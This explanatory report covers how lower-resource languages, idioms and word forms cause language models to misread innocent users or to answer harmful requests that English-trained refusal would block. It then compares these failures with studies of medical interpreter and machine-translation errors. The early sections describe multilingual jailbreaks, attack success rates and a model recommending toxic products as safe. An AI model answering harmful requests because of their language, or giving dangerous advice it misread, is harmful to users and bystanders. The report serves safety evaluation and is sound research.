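# How idiom, register and word forms in lower-resource languages lead language models into unsafe behavior

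## How can the way a language phrases something make a model unsafe?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them medical, legal and personal questions in many languages. The companies that build the models also train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, but most of that training is in English.

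In languages other than English, the wording of a request can lead a model to respond unsafely in two ways. The model may misread an innocent question, because it takes a local expression literally or misses a single letter that reverses a statement's meaning, and then give advice that harms the person who asked. Or it may understand a harmful request and carry it out, because the wording differs too much from the English requests it learned to refuse.

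### How a model reads text

A computer stores text as a string of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts that string into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The model receives only the resulting sequence of tokens. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) formally defines a tokenizer as a vocabulary, which is a finite list of permitted tokens, and a function that maps any string of bytes to a sequence of tokens from that list.

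Byte-pair encoding is the most popular way to build a model's vocabulary, according to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). It starts with single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, joins that pair into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. A frequent English word soon becomes one token, but a word from a language that hardly appears in the sample stays in fragments, and the model has to work from those. The rules a tokenizer uses to split text can also fragment words. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) reports that an English–Nepali tokenizer used about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word, and that adding more Nepali text changed nothing because a rule inherited from an older English-centered model cut the words at every vowel sign.

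The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of calculation, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When people say that a model "understands" a sentence, they mean that these calculations produce continuations that fit what the speaker meant.

### How a model learns to refuse, and why mostly in English

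Developers first pretrain a model, which means training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. English has an outsized share of this text. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* gives English as the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while the Microsoft AI for Good Research Lab's *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) gives native English speakers as 5.1% of the world's population. The rest of the web still has enough text for a large model to gain a working command of many languages.

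Pretraining does not teach a model to refuse harmful requests reliably, so developers add that behavior afterwards. In one common method, direct preference optimization, they pair each harmful request with an answer that declines and one that complies, then train the model to make the refusal more probable relative to the harmful answer. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, assembled more than 4,000 such pairs in each of 12 European languages. What a model learns from the English pairs carries over to other languages, but unevenly. After training on the English pairs alone, a large Llama model gave harmful answers to 0.05% of the test requests in English and 19.80% in Slovenian, while a smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to 2.09% in Slovenian.

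Few developers have pairs like these in many languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, give four reasons for the shortage. Recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work is slow and expensive. Expert red-teamers, who attack models by hand, produce the best data but rarely cover lower-resource languages at scale. Machine translation converts the English examples but doesn't add local ones. Existing safeguards also often make models refuse to translate or write the harmful requests that developers need for the data.

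Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French and found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. A model can therefore be reasonably fluent in a language but have little training in when to refuse requests in it. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, describe the same mismatch, in which pretraining gives models broad language ability but safety training covers far fewer languages.

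### Lower-resource languages, idiom, register and morphology

A lower-resource language is one with little text available for training models. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They called languages below 0.1% low-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% medium-resource, and those above 1% high-resource. This classification does not depend on the number of speakers. Mustafa and Wu point out that Bengali is commonly considered low-resource even though it has about 230 million native speakers. Researchers also disagree about how to classify some languages. Swahili falls below the 0.1% line, but Onuoha and colleagues treat it as mid-resource because it has more curated datasets than Hausa.

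An Indonesian who feels achy, chilled and bloated may complain of *masuk angin*, literally "enter wind". This is an idiom, a fixed expression whose meaning can't be worked out from its separate words. A model that has seen the phrase often will connect it with feeling unwell, but one that hasn't may respond with something about the weather.

Register is the variety of a language that a speaker chooses for a situation, such as formal, respectful, colloquial or dialectal. English marks respect mostly through tone and a few polite phrases, but Javanese uses different words. Friends talking casually say *mangan* for "eat", while a speaker describing a respected elder's meal says *dhahar*. The two words have the same meaning but look almost nothing alike, so a model trained mostly on text that uses one of them has learned only part of the language.

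Morphology is the way a language builds words from meaningful parts. In Swahili, *nitameza* means "I will swallow" and *sitameza* means "I will not swallow". The prefix *ni-* marks "I", *si-* marks both "I" and "not", *-ta-* marks the future, and *-meza* is the verb. When a patient uses one of these words about a tablet, only the first consonant shows whether they will take it. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026), a study of Amharic and Tigrinya, notes that tokenizers tend to split words in languages with complex morphology into too many pieces. The splits may not fall between the meaningful parts.

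### Misreading an innocent speaker

*Designing Beyond Language*, a 2025 study of AI health tools for people with limited English, includes a scenario in which a woman called Brenda has fatigue, dizziness and chest pain and asks a chatbot about possible causes. The scenario begins with her words *me siento mal*, literally "I feel bad". Spanish speakers use this sentence for both physical illness and low spirits, and the listener works out which is meant from the rest of the conversation.

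When the model receives Brenda's sentence, the tokenizer splits it into pieces and the model calculates which answers are likely to follow. If training has linked those words more closely to mood than to the body, an answer about mood is more likely. In the scenario, the chatbot suggests depression, and Brenda becomes anxious and raises it at an appointment, where the clinician points to blood tests that show signs of anemia. The scenario attributes the mistake to bias in the model and not specifically to the phrase, so it illustrates how wording could lead to such an error but doesn't prove that wording alone can cause one. Refusal training would not have helped, because a question about tiredness contains nothing to refuse and such training doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

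Spanish is also one of the languages with the most text on the web, and the problem can occur within a single language. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical language models lose accuracy when patients describe an illness in their own way. One remedy in the study has a model first extract the clinical facts and remove expressions such as "burning heat in belly" and "heavy spirit". This only works if the model can already match each expression to the right symptom.

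A more alarming case comes from Hausa. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Inuwa-Dutse in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. An ordinary user could have acted on that advice. It is harder to say whether the answers came from the wording of the questions or from a lack of knowledge about the products.

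### Answering a harmful request

When a harmful request is in English, it resembles many examples from safety training, and the model declines. The model may answer the same request if it is made in another language, in a mixture of languages, or through a local expression. In these cases, the model recovers enough of the meaning to write a useful answer, but the wording is too different from the training examples to trigger a refusal. Researchers call a request worded to get past safety training a jailbreak. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

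Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that safety systems have learned to detect harm in English-like forms and overlook it in local idioms and unfamiliar word forms. They add that these systems can also mistake harmless text for harmful when it resembles an English template. This is a position paper, and its claim about idioms and word forms needs testing for each linguistic feature separately.

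Someone who makes a harmful request can get past a model's safeguards by accident, merely by using their own language. Deng and colleagues distinguished such cases from deliberate attacks. In their example, a question about self-harm, ChatGPT's safety training worked in English and Chinese in 2023, but its answers in Thai and Swahili tended to be unsafe.

Marx and Dunaiski found in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) that translation alone no longer gets past models' safeguards effectively, although longer conversations still did. English is also not always the safest language. Neuwinger and colleagues found that the open model Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers more often to the original English requests than to the translations, while Olmo, another open model, gave them more often to the translations.

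Better comprehension should reduce misreading, but it may also make failed refusals more harmful, because a model has to understand a harmful request to help much with it.

### Refused, complied with or deflected

Many safety tests sort answers into harmful and not harmful. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of harmful test requests in seven African languages, uses three labels. A model *refuses* when it explicitly declines. It *complies* (the paper's label is "jailbroken") when it substantially does what was requested. It *deflects* when it does neither, usually because it has not understood the request, and it may go off topic or answer a different question. The table gives the percentage of answers with each label when the researchers put the requests directly to the models. The African figures are averages over six of the seven languages.

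| Model and language | Refused | Complied | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, English | 78.1 | 15.8 | 6.1 |
| All models, African languages | 62.7 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| GPT-3.5, English | 56.3 | 39.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5, African languages | 17.8 | 38.1 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, English | 76.0 | 2.1 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, African languages | 53.6 | 2.4 | 44.0 |

GPT-3.5's refusals fell by more than two thirds from English to the African languages, and confused answers replaced them. A test that counted only harmful answers would miss this change and make GPT-3.5 look slightly safer in the African languages. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because another language model, GPT-4.1, labelled the answers. On a sample that native speakers also labelled, its labels matched their majority verdict 65.1% of the time overall and only 57.0% in Amharic.

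*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) provides similar evidence. It audited 200 Chinese and Hindi answers, all from fairly small models, that had been classed as non-harmful. Of these, 40.0% were genuine refusals, and another 51.5% were deflections or failed attempts to write usable text in the language.

A refusal reflects something the model has learned about the request, whereas a deflection may only mean that the model didn't understand it. Protection that depends on misunderstanding can disappear in the next version. On one set of Amharic requests in *TukaBench*, deflections fell from 50.2% with xAI's Grok-3 to 27.4% with Grok-4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. Akinode and colleagues suggest that better comprehension can turn deflections into harmful answers, although in most of their comparisons the newer model gave fewer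 deflections and fewer harmful answers. A deflection is also a poor result for someone in distress, who gets no dangerous instructions but no help either.

Medical interpreters have much the same task as a language model when a patient uses an idiom or a negative verb. Researchers have recorded interpreters in real consultations, sorted their errors by type and judged which ones could have harmed the patient. This work is a useful comparison for language models because it offers a tested way to connect a particular wording error with its consequences.

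## What errors do medical interpreters make, and how often could they harm a patient?

Researchers find interpreting errors by transcribing a recorded consultation and marking every difference between what each person said and what the interpreter passed on. Glenn Flores, an American pediatrician, led two of the main studies of this kind.

For *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters* (2003), Flores, Laws and colleagues recorded 13 visits by Spanish-speaking families to English-speaking clinicians at a hospital's outpatient clinics for children. Hospital interpreters interpreted in six of the visits. In the rest, untrained people interpreted, including nurses, social workers and an 11-year-old sibling.

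### The five categories

An *omission* is a word or phrase that the interpreter leaves out. In one visit, the interpreter skipped a question about drug allergies. An *addition* is a word or phrase that the interpreter includes but nobody said. One interpreter told a mother to put hydrocortisone cream on her child's whole body, when the clinician had meant it only for a rash on the face.

In a *substitution*, the interpreter replaces a word or phrase with one that means something else. A nurse practitioner prescribed amoxicillin, an antibiotic taken by mouth, for a seven-year-old's ear infection. The interpreter told the mother to put it "in the ears", as Flores recounts in *Language Barriers to Health Care in the United States* (2006).

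*Editorialization* means that the interpreter passes off a personal view as part of the conversation. For example, one interpreter told a mother not to answer personal questions. *False fluency* means that the interpreter uses a wrong word or phrase, or one that doesn't exist in the language. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* gives the example of saying "ear-o" instead of *oreja* for "ear".

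Substitution and false fluency can be hard to tell apart. In *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance*, Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015) applied the same five categories to adult visits and added a sixth, for interpreters who answer a question themselves instead of passing it on. One interpreter in the study turned a blood pressure of 100 over 60 into 100 over "six hundred ten" and told the patient it was normal. The researchers coded this as false fluency, but another coder could reasonably have called it a substitution.

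After sorting the errors, Flores and colleagues identified those with potential clinical consequences. These were errors that altered, or could have altered, the history of the illness, the diagnosis, the treatment, the parent's understanding of the child's condition or the follow-up plans.

### How many errors could do harm

The 13 visits contained 396 errors. Omissions made up 52% of them, false fluency 16%, substitutions 13%, editorialization 10% and additions 8%. The raters judged that 63% of the errors could have clinical consequences. This was true of 53% of the errors made by hospital interpreters and 77% of those made by untrained ones.

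In a sample this small, one bad interpreter can distort the result. *Language Barrier* (Flores, 2006) reports that an 11-year-old sibling who interpreted made 58 errors, 84% of which had potential consequences. Those 58 were about a third of the untrained interpreters' errors. Without the child, the untrained interpreters' share of errors with potential consequences falls from 77% to roughly 73%, so the child alone doesn't explain the gap between them and the hospital's interpreters.

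Flores, Abreu and colleagues (2012) ran a larger study of the same kind, *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences*. Over 30 months they recorded 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest pediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Twenty visits had a professional interpreter, 27 had an untrained one, and ten had none. The researchers counted 1,884 errors and judged that 18% could have clinical consequences. One such error, according to Physician's Weekly, was confusing tablespoons with teaspoons of medicine, which triples the dose or cuts it to a third.

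Consequential errors made up 12% of all errors with professional interpreters, 22% with untrained ones, such as relatives or passing staff, and 20% with no interpreter. By this measure, using an untrained interpreter was no safer than having none.

Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, compared with 33 for those with less training. Only 2% of the better-trained group's errors could have had consequences for the patient, compared with 12% of the other group's. Years of experience made no measurable difference.

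The 2% figure, often used to argue for longer training, probably rests on very few mistakes. The rate was 12% both for all professional interpreters and for the less trained ones alone. If the researchers knew the training hours of every professional, the well-trained ones can have made at most about a tenth of the group's errors, or fewer than a hundred, and 2% of that is one or two errors. Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues (2023) report in *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review of 37 studies, that the difference between the groups was still statistically significant (p = 0.03), so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

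### Why 63% in one study and 18% in the other?

The number of errors per visit hardly changed between the two studies, but the number with potential consequences fell from about 19 to about six per visit. In the 2003 study, interpreters made 396 errors in 13 visits, or about 31 a visit in the paper's rounding. In the 2012 study, interpreters made 1,884 errors in 57 visits, or about 33 a visit.

The mix of interpreters can't account for the drop, because even the worst group in 2012 had a smaller share of potentially harmful errors (22%) than the best group in 2003, the hospital interpreters (53%). The change of setting, from outpatient clinics to emergency departments, is also an unlikely explanation, since it is hard to see why a mistake would matter less in an emergency.

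The raters' judgment is therefore the most likely cause, because whether an error "could have altered" someone's care depends on how improbable a chain of events the rater will accept. Nápoles and colleagues' results show how much this matters. They studied 32 visits by Spanish-speaking adults to a public hospital clinic in California and found about 27 errors per visit. Two internists graded each error from 1 (clinically insignificant) to 4 (highly significant) and put only 7.1% in the top two grades.

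The average grade, however, was 1.67, so a little over half of all the errors must have been grade 2, "mildly" significant. Counting those as well raises the share of errors that mattered from 7% to about 60%, close to Flores's figure for 2003, so the same errors can look reassuring or alarming depending on the cutoff the raters choose.

*The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* (Labaf, Shahvaraninasab and colleagues, 2019) studied 20 emergency patients in Tehran who spoke Azeri, a Turkic language of northwestern Iran, but no Persian. A researcher recorded each patient's medical history in Persian while a relative interpreted. Two Azeri-speaking physicians then listened to the recordings and counted omissions, additions and mistranslations. The paper reports that the physicians considered about half of the errors important for diagnosis or treatment, but the counts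 in its table come to 36% for one physician and 35% for the other.

| Study | Visits | Errors per visit | Share judged consequential | Consequential errors per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flores and colleagues, 2003 | 13 | 31 | 63% | 19 |
| Flores and colleagues, 2012 | 57 | 33 | 18% | 6 |
| Nápoles and colleagues | 32 | 27 | 7% (moderate or high) | 2 |
| Labaf and colleagues | 20 | 3 | 35–36% | 1 |

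The relatives who interpreted in Tehran appear to have made a tenth as many errors as American interpreters, which is hard to believe of untrained people. Their interviews lasted only about 15 minutes, and the researchers had told them to translate everything. The physicians also identified errors by listening, and a listener misses many small omissions that someone marking up a transcript line by line will catch.

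The Tehran relatives made 47 omissions and additions when they interpreted from Azeri into Persian and eight in the other direction. Labaf and colleagues think the relatives were weaker in Azeri, since Iranian schools teach in Persian and educated people may have little chance to use Azeri. If that is right, patients who speak a minority language are interpreted less accurately when they talk than when they listen, even by a family member. But Labaf and colleagues compared raw counts, and patients giving a medical history give long answers to short questions, so the relatives had more Azeri to get wrong.

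### Who makes the false-fluency errors?

In a 2003 study, false fluency made up a larger share of the errors in visits with a hospital interpreter than in visits with an untrained one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if training made interpreters safer.

According to Kwan and colleagues' review, clinicians made 76% of the false-fluency errors in the hospital interpreters' visits when they tried to speak Spanish themselves. In 58% of these cases the interpreter was out of the room or on the telephone, and in the other 42% the interpreter failed to correct the clinician. The coders counted all of these as interpreting errors, which is why the hospital interpreters' visits looked worse.

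In 2012, by contrast, professionals with at least 100 hours of training had a lower proportion of consequential errors in every category, including false fluency. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns how much false fluency occurred in a visit, whoever was speaking, while the second concerns what share of a trained interpreter's own errors could do harm.

### Which category is the most dangerous?

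Two of the studies report clinical consequences by category. The table shows Nápoles and colleagues' results, and its last column is calculated from their percentages.

| Category | Errors | Share rated moderately or highly significant | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 565 | 6.0% | 34 |
| Answering for patient or clinician | 115 | 8.7% | 10 |
| Substitution | 108 | 13.0% | 14 |
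| False fluency | 39 | 5.1% | 2 |
| Editorialization | 28 | 0% | 0 |
| Addition | 16 | 12.5% | 2 |

A substitution was about twice as likely as an omission to be serious, probably because a wrong statement sounds complete, so the listener is less likely to ask about it than about a gap. One physician said that a patient could take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter said every four. The patient had no reason to question this and could have taken six grams of acetaminophen a day instead of four. But omissions were so common that they accounted for more than half of the serious errors.

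The rarer categories have too few errors to be ranked. The 12.5% for additions is two errors out of 16, and the 5.1% for false fluency is two out of 39.

In Tehran, the first physician judged four of six mistranslations (67%) important, compared with 36% of omissions and 32% of additions. The second physician heard 11 mistranslations in the same recordings and also judged four important (36%). So mistranslation was either by far the most dangerous type of error or about as dangerous as the others, depending on the physician. Additions were much more common and accounted for 13 of the 22 errors that the first physician considered important. Relatives who lived with the patient made more additions, probably because they already knew the story and filled in details.

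The two physicians agreed perfectly on omissions in both directions, with a kappa of 1.00 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is the maximum). They agreed less on mistranslations, with a kappa of 0.58 from Persian into Azeri and 0.69 from Azeri into Persian. Anyone who knows both languages can hear that a sentence is missing, but whether a word is wrong is a matter of opinion. Flores's raters also agreed poorly in their first round. This is a problem for language models, because an answer based on a misread idiom is the kind of error that raters find hardest to agree on.

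### From potential harm to actual harm

None of these studies followed the patients to see what happened. A parent who hears the wrong dose may read the label, ask the pharmacist or ignore the advice, and the error counts as having a "potential consequence" in each case. Flores wrote in his 2006 commentary that researchers did not know how often language barriers caused medical errors.

Broader evidence suggests that language barriers hurt patients. Flores cites a study of hospitalized children in which those from Spanish-speaking families who had asked for an interpreter had more than twice the odds of a serious medical event. Nápoles and colleagues cite a study of six hospitals in which adverse events were more likely to involve physical harm when the patient had limited English. Neither finding can be traced to a type of interpreting error, and families of sicker children may be more likely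 to ask for an interpreter.

Only individual cases can link a particular phrase to a particular harm. Flores describes a two-year-old who fell off a tricycle and broke her collarbone. Her mother told a resident *se pegó*, meaning that the girl had hit herself. The resident understood that somebody had hit her and reported suspected abuse, and the authorities took the girl and her sibling from their mother for 48 hours. KFF Health News reports that a Russian speaker in upstate New York went to an emergency department with what sounded like "angina". The staff ran thousands of dollars' worth of heart tests, but the patient had a bad sore throat.

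### The case of Willie Ramirez

The most famous case concerns the Spanish word *intoxicado*. The fullest account is *An Intoxicating Error* by Gail Price-Wise, who has trained medical interpreters and interviewed the patient, his family, doctors and lawyers. She writes that on January 22, 1980, Willie Ramirez, an 18-year-old in Florida, ate a fast-food hamburger and fell unconscious that evening. His Cuban family blamed the food and tried to explain that he was *intoxicado*, which in Cuban Spanish means ill from something one has eaten. The emergency doctor took this to mean "intoxicated".

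Ramirez's girlfriend then mentioned that the couple had been arguing, and the doctor concluded that he had overdosed on purpose. He was in fact bleeding inside his skull, and the staff missed the signs for 36 hours. The bleeding left him quadriplegic, and the malpractice settlement was $71 million.

Accounts of the story differ on who used the word and who misunderstood it. In Flores's 2006 article on language barriers, Ramirez said it himself before he collapsed, and his girlfriend and her mother then repeated it to paramedics who spoke no Spanish. Van Kempen (2007), in *Legal Risks of Ineffective Communication*, writes that Ramirez's mother and girlfriend said it in an emergency department where nobody spoke Spanish, and puts the delay at nearly three days. In Michigan Public's *In The Hospital, A Bad Translation Can Destroy A Life*, an interpreter translated the word as "intoxicated".

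In Price-Wise's version, there was no interpreter because both sides believed they understood each other. Working Immigrants' *An intoxicating error* (2016), which relies on Price-Wise's research, quotes the mother's memory of speaking to the doctor in English. She recalled saying that the hamburger had "intoxicated" her son and that he had taken no alcohol or drugs.

A Spanish-speaking doctor from Bolivia was also involved. Working Immigrants says the Cuban meaning is unknown there, while Price-Wise says the doctor looked down on a working-class family and never checked the history. Some of this disagreement may be impossible to resolve, because neither the staff nor the family could remember exactly who had said what, according to Transpanish's *A translation error that cost 71 million dollars*.

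Price-Wise's account deserves the most weight here because she spoke to the people involved, and it makes the word only one cause among several. Canopy's *Intoxicado* quotes her as saying that the physical examination also pointed to an overdose at first. The quarrel seemed to supply a motive, and Price-Wise thinks the doctor associated young Cuban men with drugs. The word made this mistaken explanation sound as if it came from the family. Because the word *intoxicado* looks so much like an English word, nobody thought to call an interpreter. A word the doctor had never heard might have led him to ask for one.

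### What in the language went wrong?

The five categories describe what happened to the speaker's words. They don't identify which feature of the language caused the error, and errors with very different causes can fall into the same category.

In a study by Nápoles and colleagues, a patient said in Spanish that his chest did not hurt but that he felt unable to breathe. The interpreter dropped the negative and told the clinician, "He has pain, chest pain". The error in the tricycle case involved the small word *se*, which shows that the girl hurt herself. The *intoxicado* error arose because the word resembles the English "intoxicated" and its meaning varies from one Spanish-speaking country to another.

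An interpreter can make an error just because two words sound alike. Flores describes a 12-year-old boy with dizziness who interpreted at his own visit to a Boston emergency department. When his mother said that he had looked *pálido*, or pale, the boy told the doctor "paralyzed".

A coder could reasonably classify all four as substitutions, along with an error caused by mishearing the one consonant that separates "I will swallow" from "I will not swallow" in Swahili. The coders didn't record whether an error involved a negative or a look-alike word, so the totals can't show which kind is more dangerous.

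In the 2003 study, Flores and colleagues did not count a departure from the speaker's words as an error if it was due to idiom. This was fair to the interpreters, since a good interpreter replaces an idiom with whatever a listener in the other language would understand. But it means we can't use the 396 errors to work out how often idioms cause problems, or how serious those problems are.

Colloquial words are nearly as hard to score. A local name for mumps may be the clearest word for one family but unknown to another that speaks the same language, so the coder has to know where a family comes from before deciding whether the interpreter made a mistake.

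Researchers who train interpreters sort errors differently. Liu (2025), in *An analysis of errors in Chinese–Spanish sight translation by Chinese university students*, collected 294 recordings from 73 students of Spanish in Beijing. In sight translation, the interpreter translates a written text aloud. The 19 Chinese texts covered subjects such as monetary policy and studying abroad, and students had two minutes to read each one before translating it.

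Liu found 2,923 errors, about ten per recording, and gave each two labels. The first label shows whether the student omitted, added or substituted something, much as in Flores's scheme. The second shows the linguistic level of the error. Lexical errors involve the choice and form of words, syntactic errors involve sentence structure, and grammatical errors involve things like agreement, verb endings, prepositions and articles.

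Liu used the second label to identify what the students had found difficult. Lexical errors were concentrated in sentences with abstract words, poetic phrases and four-character expressions, which are Chinese set phrases, many of them idioms. Syntactic errors were concentrated in long or complicated sentences, and grammatical errors where Spanish and Chinese differ most. Spanish adjectives agree with their nouns in gender and number, and Spanish verbs change their endings for person and tense, but Chinese has no equivalent of either.

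Substitutions were far more common than omissions among Liu's students, the reverse of what Flores and Nápoles found in hospitals. The difference in task probably explains much of this. A hospital interpreter has to remember a parent's whole answer and loses parts of it, while the students had the text in front of them. A machine working from a written transcript is closer to the students in this respect.

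Liu's method would suit the study of idiom and word forms much better than the medical one, but the recordings come from a classroom, with no patient. Liu coded the errors alone and did not rate their possible consequences. A wrong gender ending and a wrong number count equally as grammatical errors, although a patient can ignore the first and might take the wrong dose because of the second.

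## Do machines make the same errors as interpreters?

A hospital can replace an interpreter with an app that translates aloud between doctor and patient, or with a program that translates written instructions. A patient can also ask a chatbot instead of a doctor. Researchers have tested both uses, and several have judged the machines' errors much as Flores judged the interpreters', by whether each one could affect the patient's care.

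### A translation app against trained interpreters

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) used 14 passages of physicians' speech from recorded outpatient visits, averaging about 79 words each. An investigator read each passage aloud to Google Translate's voice mode, including every "ah" and "um", and the app translated it into six languages. One trained interpreter per language interpreted the same passages from the original recordings.

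Professional translators who hadn't seen the originals then translated all the results back into English. Two researchers compared these back-translations with what the physicians had said. A clinician with 25 years of experience decided which discrepancies were clinically significant, without knowing the language or whether a person or the app had translated.

The app made clinically significant errors in 28 of its 84 translations (33.3%), and the interpreters made them in four of theirs (4.8%). The table shows how many of the 14 passages had such an error.

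| Language | App | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

The researchers classed Spanish and Vietnamese as common languages and the other four as less common. The app's error rate was 14.3% in the first group and 42.9% in the second. The second group's rate rises to 45% without Arabic, which has much more text on the web than the other three languages in that group.

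Mistranslating one small word can cause an error of this kind. In one passage, a physician gave an instruction that applied "every morning even if you don't have a headache". The back-translation read "If you don't have a headache every morning", so the patient would have heard a condition that the physician did not intend. The coders were more lenient about "swelling" for "cyst", because a cyst looks and feels like a swelling.

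These percentages can't be compared with the 63% and 18% in Flores's two studies, which are shares of all errors. Feinberg and colleagues counted passages, so a passage with five serious errors counts once.

The study is small, and its results for human interpreters depend on very few people. The Amharic interpreter made three of the interpreters' four clinically significant errors, almost as many as the app made in Amharic. None of the interpreters had national certification, and their training was a four-week course. One clinician made all the clinical judgments.

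The coding may also have exaggerated the difference between the app and the interpreters. The two researchers agreed well on 20 passages they both checked (a kappa of 0.85), but after that one coded the app's translations and the other coded the interpreters'. The clinician reviewed only the passages they had marked as wrong, so if the researcher coding the app was stricter, the gap would have widened. That could hardly explain a sevenfold difference, but the true ratio might be smaller.

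### Wrong words are more common than missing ones

Feinberg and colleagues did not count errors by type, but Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues (2025) did. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* describes their test of Google Translate at a children's hospital in Toronto in early 2023. A professional interpreter played the parent of a child with a fever and a cough, and a bilingual clinician played an English-speaking doctor. They worked through the same 109 paragraphs in Spanish, French, Urdu, Arabic and Mandarin.

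Speakers who noticed a mistake could repeat the paragraph up to twice. With these repeats, the app correctly conveyed between 83.5% (Urdu) and 95.4% (French) of the paragraphs.

Across the five languages, the app recorded a wrong word in 69 paragraphs, added words in 15 and left words out in only five. Hospital interpreters, who work from memory, mostly err by leaving things out. An app doesn't rely on memory in this way, but it can misrecognize speech. In the French test it transcribed "little one" as "Italy won", an error similar to that of the boy who interpreted for himself in Boston and turned "pale" into "paralyzed".

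In other cases, the app recognized a word correctly but translated the wrong meaning. In Arabic, a "term baby" became a "word baby". In Arabic, Urdu and Mandarin, a child's congestion became a traffic jam. A parent's remark in French that a child was very congested, *il est vraiment enrhumé*, was translated as "he is really pissed off". The most worrying errors involved numbers. An Urdu-speaking parent mentioned two or three extra diapers, and the doctor heard "between one and 2000 diapers".

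The app displayed a transcript of what it had heard, so speakers could check their own words. This helped them catch 22 of 26 misinterpretations in Spanish but only five of 17 in Mandarin. A transcript in the speaker's own language reveals a misheard word but not a bad translation, so the parent who talked about diapers would have seen a correct sentence in Urdu. In total, 34 of the 89 misinterpretations went unnoticed during the conversation.

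Machines also leave things out, and one omission can be serious. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) compared translations of 34 sets of discharge instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital. A Microsoft system and professional translators each translated them into four languages. In one asthma plan, the machine kept the words "I do not feel good" but dropped the instruction to take rescue medicine. In an instruction to check a tube's position before each feeding, it mistranslated a feeding tube that runs through the nose to the stomach as a "test tube".

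Other translators divided the instructions into 148 sections and scored them without being told which version came from the machine. The table shows the percentage of sections with an error that could delay or impair care, or harm the patient.

| Language | Machine | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

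The Somali result is what one would expect of a language with little training text. But Chinese has plenty, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Martos and colleagues note that machine translation tends to be worse between languages with very different sentence structures. The hospital had tried to improve the system with its own translated leaflets, but used the improved version only for Vietnamese, so this doesn't explain the gap between Spanish and Somali.

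The Microsoft system was built only to translate, and large language models may do better. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) had three tools translate four sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese in September 2024. Professional translators found potentially harmful errors in the translations by Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot but none in ChatGPT-4's. ChatGPT-4's result is encouraging, but 12 translations per tool are too few to provide strong evidence.

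In a larger test of more recent models, *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 medical documents into eight languages. The researchers translated the results back into English and used software to score how closely the meaning matched the original, with 1 being a perfect match. Tagalog (0.950) and Haitian Creole (0.955), the two lower-resource languages, scored about the same as Spanish (0.954) and Vietnamese (0.953).

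This result is encouraging for leaflets, which use formal, carefully edited English. It is less informative about rare, dangerous errors, because no bilingual person checked the translations. A similarity score for a whole document may barely change if the translation loses the "even" in "even if".

### When a machine writes down the interpreter's mistakes

Some doctors now use an AI scribe, a program that drafts medical notes from the audio of a consultation. When an interpreter is in the room, the audio contains everything twice, once in each language, so the program could in principle detect when the two versions differ.

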